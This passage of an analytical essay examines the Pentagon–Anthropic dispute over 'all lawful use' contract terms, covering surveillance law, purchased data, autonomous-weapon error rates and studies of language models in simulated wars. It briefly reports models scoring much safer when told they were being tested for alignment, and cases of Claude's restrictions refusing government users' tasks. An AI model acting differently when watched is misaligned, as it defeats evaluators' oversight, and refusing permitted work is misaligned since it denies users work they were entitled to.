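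The administration moved the programme under the surveillance court one part at a time. The court approved bulk collection of internet records in July 2004 and of phone records in May 2006, in both cases under statutes that Congress had written for narrower purposes. It approved the interception of content in January 2007, and Congress gave that interception a new legal basis with a temporary law that year and with Section 702 in 2008.

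Most Americans learned of the phone records in June 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave documents to journalists. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute the government relied on had never authorised the collection. The next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection of phone records. The phone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them using a specific term such as a phone number. The act ended only this part of the programme, although Astral Codex Ten credits it with ending all of it. The NSA had already stopped gathering internet records in bulk in 2011, and the interception of content continued under Section 702.

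Bulk collection of phone records lasted 14 years, and for more than four of those years no court had approved it. The government maintained throughout that the collection was lawful. An AI company required to support every lawful use would have had no public ruling to cite against the programme, and probably would not have known it existed.

This history also supports the case for relying on the law, because government lawyers objected, a court eventually ruled against the phone programme and Congress ended it. But the correction took more than a decade and depended on a leak.

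### Data that the government buys

Commercially acquired data is personal data that a government buys from companies instead of obtaining by legal order. Phone apps, advertisers and shops record where people go and what they read and buy. Data brokers combine these records and sell them to customers that include government agencies.

The warrant rule mostly does not cover these sales. The broker sells willingly, so the government can argue that it has not searched anyone and has only bought what other customers can buy. Federal privacy law restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it does not cover many brokers and app makers. FISA's wiretap rules do not normally apply to buying existing records. The Pentagon's manual for carrying out Executive Order 12333 counts information as publicly available if the public can get it by subscription or purchase.

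Government agencies have held to this view since *Carpenter*. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Wyden that it did not think the ruling required a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence. The NSA, also part of the Pentagon, told him in December 2023 that it buys records of internet traffic, including some between computers inside the United States. The FBI confirmed to the Senate in March 2026 that it still buys location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). Astral Codex Ten treats phone location as the main enforceable exception to the government's freedom to analyse data it has bought, but the exception has little practical effect if an agency can buy from a broker what it would need a warrant to demand from a phone company.

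Defenders of the purchases say it would be odd to deny the government records that any marketing firm can buy, but the government, unlike a marketing firm, can arrest and prosecute people. POGO, a watchdog group, proposes barring agencies from buying anything for which they would otherwise need a warrant, court order or subpoena. Under this rule, agencies could still buy an ordinary phone directory.

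The intelligence agencies do have internal rules on buying sensitive data, which the executive branch wrote and can change. *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* describes a policy, last amended in February 2025, that requires the agencies to assess, approve and safeguard these purchases. In September 2026 they published their first report on what they buy. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, welcomes the new figures on sensitive data and spending, but complains that federal police agencies publish nothing comparable. The Brennan Center (2026) reports that an earlier working group had warned that nobody in the intelligence agencies knew exactly what they had bought or how they used it.

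The Pentagon called mass domestic surveillance illegal, while Amodei called some of it legal. Purchased data largely explains the difference. The Pentagon is right if the phrase means intercepting Americans' calls in bulk, but Amodei is right if it includes building profiles of millions of people from purchased records.

### Bills on data purchases

Congress has not closed this gap. In 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying location data and certain communications records, but the Senate did not pass it. Several bills in the current Congress combine a similar ban with changes to Section 702. The broadest is the Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which Wyden introduced in March with another Democrat and two Republicans.

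| Bill | Searches for Americans in Section 702 data | Data purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Government Surveillance Reform Act (S. 4082) | Warrant, with emergency exceptions | Ban on buying Americans' data without a warrant |
| SAFE Act (S. 3893) | Warrant | Limits on purchases |
| Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act | Warrant, with exceptions | Limits for police and intelligence agencies |
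| H.R. 8035 | No change; extends Section 702 as it was | None |

The important detail for a Pentagon supplier is which agencies a ban would bind. A summary from Rep. Lofgren's office describes the ban in the Government Surveillance Reform Act as covering the federal government, but the Senate text puts it under a heading that mentions only federal law enforcement. A ban confined to law enforcement could leave out the NSA. A separate House intelligence bill does mention defense intelligence, but the relevant section is only meant to stop its agencies from buying the same data twice.

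None of the four bills in the table had become law by late November 2026. In August, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, was still urging Senate committees to advance the purchase ban. Several of the bills would also renew Section 702, so their prospects depend partly on the outcome of the renewal debate.

### An illustration of cost as a limit

For most of history, the government could not have examined everyone's records even where the law allowed it, because it could not have paid enough people to read them. Justice Samuel Alito made this point in a 2012 case about a GPS tracker, writing that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were practical.

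As a hypothetical example, suppose one million people each send 50 short messages a day, and an agency already holds all 50 million.

- A person who needs five seconds per message would take about 69,000 hours to read one day's messages. That is a day's work for some 8,700 people on eight-hour shifts. At an assumed $20 an hour it costs about $1.4 million.
- At 30 tokens a message (a token is a word or part of a word), a model would read 1.5 billion tokens. Anthropic's published price for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was $1 per million input tokens when it came out in October 2025. At that rate the reading costs $1,500.
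- If the model also writes a five-token verdict on each message, at the same model's price of $5 per million output tokens, that adds $1,250.

The total is $2,750 a day, about a five-hundredth of the cost of human readers. Covering all of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States would cost around $730,000 a day with a model, or require some 2.3 million human readers. A model would also make mistakes, and if it wrongly flagged one message in a hundred, 500,000 messages from the original million people would need a second look. An agency could also afford the 87 people needed to check them.

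The calculation shows that the cost of reading no longer protects people whose messages the government holds. It does not show that any agency reads messages this way or could lawfully get them. Federal law generally stops phone companies from selling the contents of customers' texts to the government. An agency could more realistically use location histories and browsing records, which brokers do sell. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. Senator Angus King of Maine, quoted by Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable*, worries more about data the government already has, such as tax, Social Security and health records.

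Astral Codex Ten probably overstates the case when it says that an agency could lawfully use a model today to give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise First Amendment rights such as speech and protest. But the act has an exception for authorised law enforcement, and an agency could say that it was scoring security risks, not opinions. People would also struggle to challenge a secret score in court, because they would first have to show that they had one.

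## The case for refusing only what is illegal

Defenders of the lawful-use standard want legislators, judges and commanders, rather than software companies, to decide which military uses of AI are acceptable. They hold this even though American law lets the Pentagon do some things that many people would object to, such as building profiles from purchased records. They say a developer that dislikes a lawful use can campaign for a new law or decline to sell to the military, but should not write its own exceptions into a contract.

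### The tested-framework argument

Officials and executives have made this case in pieces, in interviews, social media posts and court papers. Put together, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Commanders, investigators and judges have applied the legal rules to hard cases for decades.
2. Military lawyers, courts and legislatures have refined the rules as those cases exposed problems.
3. People who break the rules face penalties.
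4. The people who make the rules answer to voters.
5. A company's usage policy has none of these features.
6. Therefore, a developer that supplies a military should refuse only what the law forbids.

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, came close to the first two premises in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026). He said the department already works under many restrictions, policies and safety tests, imposed by its own bureaucracy and by regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration. In a later podcast interview, which CDR Salamander (2026) transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, Michael compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that when the Pentagon buys a plane from Boeing or Lockheed, it decides where to fly it. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) adds that private industry supplied radar, jet engines and GPS without a veto over their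 military use.

The aircraft comparison is weaker than it looks, because manufacturers do limit a plane's speed and load, and pilots respect those limits. Amodei described Anthropic's restrictions in much this way in an email of January 15, 2026, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He said Anthropic based them on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. This reasoning fits the objection to fully autonomous weapons, since Amodei thought Claude too unreliable for them. It fits the objection to mass surveillance less well, because Anthropic objected to what even a perfectly reliable system would make possible, as well as warning that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

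Restrictions on use are also common in commerce. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that suppliers often limit a technology to certain countries or industries, or bar children from using it.

The five premises show at most that the law is a better rule than a usage policy if a military must choose between them. But a military can obey both, because a red line only removes options that the law leaves open. A defender of the lawful-use standard therefore also has to show that the extra rule does harm. There are two arguments for this, one about democratic authority and the other about military operations.

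### Elected officials and private companies

Hegseth made the democratic argument on February 27, when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same argument in April. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, he wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, not to a tech company.

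Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, would let the government decide even which customers he may sell to. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who wants defense companies to set stricter limits than the law does on whom they work with wants a "corporatocracy". In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), he says the Pentagon won because it made sure that the chain of command, not a company, was responsible for the use of force.

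A narrower version of the argument is easier to defend. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court.

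Some people who distrust the Pentagon also think that elected governments should set the limits. Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should be as capable as it can within the law, and that if the public finds some of the results unacceptable, the country needs new laws. An article in Tech Policy Press that criticises "all lawful use" likewise accepts that governments should set the standards, rather than shareholders or founders. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) describes procurement decisions and companies' internal safety designs as increasingly replacing treaties and customary law in shaping the use of force. Limits set by a company are fragile because the company can drop them, as Anthropic did with most of its own restrictions during a few months of bargaining.

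The political scientist Amy Zegart has objected that nobody elected Anthropic. Henderson, in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, replies that nobody elects recruits either, and that a person who fears being used for bad ends is free not to enlist. He argues that Anthropic was only stating its own limits. The analogy is a better defense of a company that refuses to sell than of one that sells with exceptions, since a soldier who has enlisted cannot choose which lawful orders to obey. But Anthropic's two exceptions were in its terms from the start, so it was more like a doctor who joins an army on the agreed condition of only treating patients.

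Thayer concedes that a company may refuse to sell to the military at all. Since that denies the military every use, it seems strange that the company may not sell with two exceptions. He answers that the military comes to depend on what it has bought. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael described recognising this dependence on the All-In podcast. After the Maduro raid, he realised that a refusal by the software could endanger troops in the next operation, and that the Pentagon had no other supplier. Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified work until shortly before that interview.

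Dependence on one supplier is a real danger, but the Pentagon can reduce it by buying from others, as it soon did. The military then loses little when one company refuses. The democratic objection would be much stronger if every capable developer drew the same line, because together they would impose a ban that no legislature had passed. In early 2026, however, officials said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to let the military use their AI for "all lawful purposes" in unclassified work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*.

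### What commanders need to know in advance

An officer who plans an operation around a tool needs to know what it will do, when it will fail and who can change it. Rules that differ by supplier make this harder. Suppose a headquarters uses one company's model to sort reports from its sensors and keeps another's as a backup. If the first model goes down during an attack, the staff should be able to switch at once. But if the second company's terms forbid part of the task, the staff have to know that and find another way to do that part. The problem grows when a task passes through several models, because the strictest supplier's terms then limit the whole chain. Michael gave the need for redundancy as his reason for wanting every developer on the "same exact terms".

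CDR Salamander, a military blogger who served at the headquarters of the NATO-led force in Kabul, compares limits set by AI suppliers to the "national caveats" he had to plan around, which were restrictions each allied government placed on its own troops. A district might have 2,500 soldiers, but only 100 could go on combat missions, and most of the others could not leave their base.

The comparison shows the drawbacks of such limits, but the caveats came from governments that answered to their own voters, and the alliance accepted them for years because restricted troops were more useful than none. Planners could also work around a caveat once they knew exactly what it said. A vague restriction is worse, because a cautious planner has to avoid anything it might cover.

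A lawful-use clause removes doubt about whether the contract allows a task, but the model may still unpredictably refuse the task or get it wrong. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. OpenAI's agreement permits all lawful purposes, but the company also relies on technical safeguards that could block a request. At the appeals court hearing in May, according to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach*, Judge Gregory Katsas asked the government's lawyer what was wrong with restricting lethal autonomous use if the model was not reliable enough to choose which bombs to drop. She answered that the restrictions amounted to "an operational veto", which Anthropic could apply based on its own view of what was lawful.

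Katsas later wrote the September opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (2026), which sided with the government. He gave weight to evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which he said had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. The California court had considered a similar concern and found that a deployed Claude model does not change, that Anthropic cannot access it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it.

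Testing cannot cover every prompt, so some doubt remains about every supplier's model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box". Even a Lawfare article critical of the supply chain risk designation grants that, from the government's side, Claude raises some concerns about vendor reliability. Those concerns are a good reason to test models and keep backups, but a weaker reason to insist on the same wording in every contract.

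### The disputed phone call

The Pentagon's evidence for the operational argument includes a remark that Anthropic denies making. In a sworn declaration of March 24, 2026, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders made the remark at a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025. By his account, they told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the red lines.

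He had given Pirate Wires a fuller account earlier that month. He said he had asked about a barrage of hypersonic missiles, with 90 seconds to respond and no human able to do so. He said he was told that this might be an exception, but that he should call each time he needed one. He added that 20 people in the room could confirm the exchange.

Accounts differ on the details. In the podcast interview that CDR Salamander transcribed, the missile was Chinese and Michael had two minutes. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a defense official who described an intercontinental ballistic missile fired at the United States and apparently placed the meeting in January. Anthropic called that official's account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense. According to the newsletter Dear Hueman (2026), Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, swore in a declaration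 that nobody at the company had asked for an approval role in military operations.

The California court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy, though it did not decide who said what in the meeting. It also noted that when Michael accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role", he was referring to the company's offer to allow exceptions.

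If Michael remembers correctly, Anthropic offered to discuss exceptions by phone, which is looser than a flat ban, but a phone call is useless when a missile arrives in 90 seconds. Writing the exceptions down beforehand would avoid that delay. The two sides seem to have begun doing so, since Michael says Anthropic agreed to an exception for shooting down a swarm of drones over a sleeping base. But he objects that he "can't know every exception for a three-million-person department".

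That objection is stronger than the one about the phone call, because it applies to any list of exceptions, however carefully drafted. Under the law, commanders handle unforeseen cases by applying general principles and consulting lawyers. Senior officers can delegate authority before the fighting starts, so nobody has to telephone a supplier. Still, Michael formed his view while reading 25 pages of restrictions, which he says even barred planning a strike with missiles or bombs. A developer that makes only two exceptions has far fewer cases to foresee than one that writes a list that long.

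### How often courts test the rules

Courts have indeed refined the rules for ordinary police work. A defendant who faces prison has a strong reason to challenge a search, a judge hears both sides, and the ruling is usually public. The *Carpenter* case on phone location records began with such a challenge. Military and intelligence work seldom produces such cases.

One obstacle is standing, the rule that only people who have suffered or clearly face a concrete injury may sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations could not challenge Section 702. They could not show that the government would intercept their messages, because it keeps its targets secret.

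People who get past that obstacle may face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued over the NSA's interception of internet traffic. A federal appeals court ended the case in 2021 because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

Judges are even more reluctant to review attacks abroad. After American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998, the owners disputed the government's claim that the factory had links to terrorism. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to decide whether the attack had been justified, holding that such questions belong to the president and Congress. The same court was similarly cautious in April 2026, when it declined to suspend Anthropic's designation. According to the Civil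 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during a war.

Other bodies do check the government. The surveillance court, which reviews intelligence programmes in secret, found the FBI's improper searches for Americans. Inspectors general investigate complaints, and congressional committees receive classified briefings. But these bodies depend heavily on what the agencies report about themselves, and outsiders often cannot see which interpretations of the law the bodies have accepted.

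Penalties are also less certain than the argument implies. The law punishes deliberate crimes but mostly excuses honest mistakes. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a bomber. The Pentagon admitted the error but disciplined nobody. Mistakes made with AI are likely to be treated the same way, because an officer who relied on a tested and approved system will usually have acted in good faith. The threat of punishment is therefore least effective against the kind of failure Amodei feared from unreliable models. But a company faces no legal penalty at all if it quietly gives up a red line.

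### Who decides what "lawful" means

When no court rules, the executive branch interprets the legal limits on its own conduct, as it did with the surveillance programmes after September 2001. Its lawyers may be careful and honest, but they work for the officials whose plans they review.

Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) is skeptical of the phrase "any lawful use" because of how the current administration understands its duties under international law. Since September 2025, for example, American forces have killed people on boats that the government accuses of carrying drugs. The administration says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels and that the attacks are lawful, but many scholars of the law of war consider them illegal killings. Under a lawful-use clause, a supplier that agreed with the scholars would still have to support the attacks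 unless the contract gave it some say over what "lawful" means.

Opinio Juris also reports that defense officials argue the Pentagon needs freedom from corporate limits because operations take place in grey zones. Officials may well need flexibility there, but their argument undercuts the claim that the law is well tested, because nobody has yet settled what the law requires in a grey zone.

Military lawyers are an important check inside the Pentagon, but their reading of the law can shift. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a style of legal advice that has emerged as the military prepares for a large and possibly existential war. Lawyers who take this approach worry about readings that would unduly limit commanders, although such a war would kill very many civilians. Commanders in a war for national survival do need workable rules, but this approach can change what counts as lawful without any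 new treaty or statute. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders.

The executive can also rewrite many of the more detailed rules. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten makes this point about the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is the clearest example. A new secretary can replace that directive, so it offers little of the stability claimed in the tested-framework argument.

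The democratic argument treats "the government" as a single decision-maker. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, more usefully separates the executive branch from Congress and asks whether either should set the limits instead of a company. Voters elect the president, who appoints Hegseth with the Senate's consent, so Hegseth's decisions have some democratic authority, but less than a statute, which members of both parties debate in public. Senator Angus King told Chalfant that Congress was doing nothing and that the complexity of AI had "sort of stymied" it. Mike Rounds said it was too early to know whether the technology needed more limits. Lawfare finds some merit on both sides but objects that a defense secretary and a startup's chief executive were negotiating the terms with no democratic input. That criticism applies to a lawful-use clause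 as much as to a red line, since both result from the same negotiation.

A company that refuses to support a use Congress has considered and allowed is setting its judgment against a democratic decision. But if Congress has never examined the use, "lawful" may mean only that no legislator has dealt with it yet.

### Old principles and new technology

Defenders of the law can answer that legislators never foresee new technology and that general principles have been enough before. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, advised in 1996 that the principles of the law of armed conflict apply to all weapons, including future ones. The duty to distinguish civilian from military targets plainly requires a fighter-bomber pilot to spare a hospital, even though no treaty written for fighter-bombers does. American judges have extended a constitutional rule from the 1790s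 to thermal cameras and mobile phones.

Existing law has a mixed record of governing new technology. A 1936 protocol required submarines to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in safety before sinking it. Surfaced submarines were too vulnerable to do this, and both Germany and the United States largely ignored the rule in the Second World War. The Supreme Court held in 1928 that a wiretap was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, and did not reverse itself until 1967. If courts took as long to decide how the amendment applies to language models, Americans would wait until the 2060s for an answer, while Hegseth wants the military to have new models within 30 days of their release.

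AI also changes the number of decisions, which may matter more than any new kind of weapon. If Claude helped with 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, that is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once and may have prepared targets days earlier, so the figure does not show that anyone skipped a check. But the rules on precautions developed when a staff could examine only a limited number of targets a day, and they set no minimum time for a person to verify each one. Another Tech Policy Press article argues that soldiers who merely rubber-stamp an AI-generated list of targets break the existing law. That is probably right, and it supports the view that the old principles still apply. But a violation would be difficult to prove, because an approval after ten seconds can look the same in a log as one after ten minutes.

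The best remaining defence of the lawful-use standard is that even a flawed public rule may be better than a private one. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can hold hearings on a directive, as well as pass laws like the one that eventually stopped the bulk collection of phone records. Voters cannot remove Amodei, no outside body reviews how Anthropic interprets its own policy, and the company has investors to satisfy. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) traces the dispute to gaps in governance that predate the Trump administration, and describes usage policies as a poor way to fill them.

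This argument would be decisive if a company's red lines replaced the law, but they add to it. If a developer wrongly refuses a use, the military loses one supplier's help and can usually hire another, whereas if the law wrongly permits a use, the people under surveillance or attack are harmed and may never find out. This comparison therefore favours relying on law alone mainly when the military has no substitute supplier or cannot find one in time.

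### Uses that the argument covers well or badly

| Use of AI | Who tests the rules | Strength of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing phone records for a criminal case | Defendants and judges, mostly in public | Strong |
| Shooting down missiles or drones that attack a base | Commanders, with decades of practice in using automatic defenses | Strong |
| Helping an officer choose a target for a planned strike | Military lawyers, mostly in secret | Fairly strong when few targets need review, weaker when there are thousands |
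| Searching intercepted messages for Americans | A secret court, relying largely on the agencies' reports | Moderate |
| Attacking without a human decision in places where civilians live | Pentagon officials, under a directive they can change | Weak |
| Profiling Americans from purchased data | Agency lawyers, under rules that the executive wrote | Weak |

The argument is strongest for missile defense. The military has long experience with it, interception puts few civilians at risk, and a delay could kill the people the system protects. A developer that reserved the right to approve each use would add danger and very little protection.

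Of the two weak cases, autonomous weapons have more support than purchased data. Congress requires reports on autonomous weapons and has chosen not to ban them, so the Pentagon can claim some democratic approval for building them, even though nobody has tested the rules on many autonomous attacks near civilians. Congress has considered restricting data purchases but has not done so, and the people in the databases have almost no way to challenge the purchases in court.

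## The case for refusing some lawful uses

Anthropic and its supporters have offered four reasons for a developer to refuse a lawful use, and they often mix them together. A developer may know that its model is too unreliable for the task. Congress may have written the relevant law before the capability existed. A supplier can decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong. And a machine may carry out an order to abuse power where a soldier could refuse.

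These reasons support different limits, and some will last much longer than others.

| Reason for refusing | Limit it supports | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too unreliable | No attacks without a human decision wherever the model makes too many mistakes | Tests showing that mistakes are rare enough |
| The law is older than the capability | No bulk profiling of Americans from purchased records | A decision by Congress to ban or allow the practice |
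| The supplier thinks the use is wrong | Whatever the company's leaders will not help with | A change of mind or of management |
| Soldiers can refuse orders | Enough people in any use of force that an abusive order needs their cooperation | Perhaps nothing, since better machines need fewer people |

### Anthropic's stated reasons

Amodei gave different reasons for his two exceptions. In emails to Emil Michael cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in autonomous weapons and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued there that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never had to consider when they wrote current laws.

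In public, he used more moral language. In a January essay he called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in democracies. In February he wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. A declaration in the court case says that giving up the limits would contradict the company's "deeply held values".

Anthropic does not appear to object to autonomous weapons on principle, since Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable. He said the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

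### How a small error rate produces many wrong attacks

Suppose an autonomous weapon scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. It correctly classifies 99% of the targets and 99% of the other objects. It therefore flags 99 targets, but also 1% of the 9,900 other objects, which is another 99. If it attacks everything it flags, half of its attacks are on objects that aren't lawful targets, even though its maker can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy.

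The result depends on how rare the targets are as well as on the accuracy. If the system is right with probability *a* about any object, and a share *p* of the objects are targets, then the share of attacks that are wrong is:

(1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) ÷ [(1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) + *ap*]

| Accuracy | 1 object in 1,000 is a target | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% wrong | 84% | 32% | 5% |
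| 99% | 91% | 50% | 8% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 99.99% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Half the attacks are wrong whenever the error rate equals the share of objects that are targets. If one object in a hundred is a target, the weapon needs an accuracy of about 99.99% to limit wrong attacks to one in a hundred. The same software could be acceptable against a column of tanks in the desert, where most objects are targets, but disastrous in a town.

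A real weapon need not make both kinds of error equally often. Its designers could set it to fire only at high confidence, so that it finds 80 of the 100 targets but mistakes only one in a thousand of the other objects for a target. It would then make about 80 correct attacks and 10 wrong ones, so about 11% of its attacks would be wrong.

A human check can help about as much. If a person reviews the original 198 flags, approves every real target and catches nine in ten of the mistakes, about 10 of the remaining 109 attacks are wrong. But if the reviewer has no time and approves everything, half of the attacks are still wrong.

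The calculation also leaves out enemy decoys and the tendency of software to repeat its mistakes, both of which could make the results worse. All 99 wrong attacks might hit the same kind of farm vehicle, for example. But soldiers misidentify targets too, so a fair comparison would be with trained people in the same conditions, and the example includes no figure for them.

Amodei's emails cited Anthropic's knowledge of how Claude fails, but that knowledge is less informative about battlefields, which the Pentagon understands better. The Pentagon also runs its own tests on each version of Claude. If the two sides differed only in the information they had, they could share it, and no contractual ban would be necessary.

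A ban makes more sense if the customer might go ahead despite the supplier's warning. In his January memorandum, quoted in The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commanders may be right to accept such a risk in wartime, but a supplier that expects its product to kill the wrong people does not have to agree.

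### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have begun to measure how language models behave in military decisions, although these tests are closer to decision support than to controlling a weapon in flight. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three models. In each crisis, six copies of the same model played six anonymous countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions were military strikes, including five on plainly civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

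| Model | Crises with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per crisis |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 16.7% | 0.90 |

The choices also became more harmful as the crises went on. For strikes on civilian sites and on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as ports, expected civilian deaths per strike rose from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

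LLaMA-3.1 picked a civilian target at least once in most crises. Each crisis allowed up to 252 choices, with six countries making up to three choices a turn for 14 turns. If the countries used them all, the model picked a civilian target less than 2% of the time. As in the targeting example, a low error rate per decision is not reassuring when there are many decisions.

Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression. The study had no human players for comparison, so it cannot show that officers would have done better. With 30 crises per model, the difference in the average number of civilian strikes was statistically significant only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

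Knowing the rules does not seem to be the main difficulty. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o tied for the best score, 95.4%, yet it chose to hit civilian targets in about a third of the crises in Drinkall's simulations. The two tests are too different for a strict comparison, but a high score on the questions is weak evidence of good conduct in the simulations.

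Newer models have done better at proposing lawful plans. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. It asked each model what to do and measured how often the recommendation respected the applicable legal limits. Claude Opus 4.6's recommendations did so 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro's 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85%.

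Those figures support what Amodei was writing that winter, since even the best model proposed something unlawful about one time in twelve. They may understate how often the models did this, because three of the nine, including Claude and GPT, also acted as the judges, though they had to follow checklists written by experts in military law.

Three small models that can run on a laptop complied only 31% to 38.5% of the time. Compressing one of them further to save memory cut its compliance rate from 31% to 7.5%. This matters for autonomous weapons because a drone whose radio link is jammed cannot connect to a large model in a data centre and has to use whatever model fits on board.

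Even a good test score may not carry over to real operations. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. Without the sentence, the chance of winning had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, but a weapons tester who makes the purpose of the test obvious could get a misleadingly safe result.

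The most recent models are also less dependable with images than with text. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a November study of how consistently models perform, used a measure that requires success on all four of four attempts. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text alone, but between 64% and 89% when the tasks included images. GPT-6.2 Astra lost only 8 points on images, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 lost 46. The tasks were not military, and a weapon would more likely use specialised recognition software than a chatbot. Still, anyone who wants to put a frontier model in charge of a weapon has to trust it to interpret a camera feed correctly.

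### When better models remove the objection

These studies measured different things, so they do not show a rate of improvement. But models are getting better quickly, and an objection based only on reliability will weaken as they improve. It may disappear first at sea or in the desert, where lawful targets make up a large share of what a weapon's sensors detect.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has changed its view. It has released stronger models since February, but the reasons the California court attributed to it in August still came from the winter's emails and declarations in the case. Amodei's February statement set no threshold for future models to meet. This is a weakness, because the Pentagon cannot tell when the restriction will end and Anthropic could always ask for more testing.

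A developer could avoid this by stating the test in advance. It might agree to lift the restriction for a particular kind of target and terrain once the system makes no more mistaken attacks than trained crews in the same conditions. The test would have to include decoys and jamming, and give the model no sign that it was being tested.

Critics can fairly say that Anthropic presented a red line based on the limits of present technology as a matter of conscience. Fourteen of its supporters, scholars who filed a court brief as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), called their position on autonomous weapons "more strident than Anthropic's". They argue that a just attack requires a person to judge whether the force is proportionate and who is a civilian. In their view, this judgment takes practical wisdom that pattern matching cannot replace, so no improvement in accuracy would satisfy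 them.

Anthropic's position is still a moral one in an ordinary sense. An engineer who refuses to certify a weak bridge acts on conscience, even though she would certify it after repairs. But she should tell the town that repairs would be enough. A developer that calls a temporary limit a matter of principle will later find it hard to explain why it lifted the limit.

### Laws written before the capability existed

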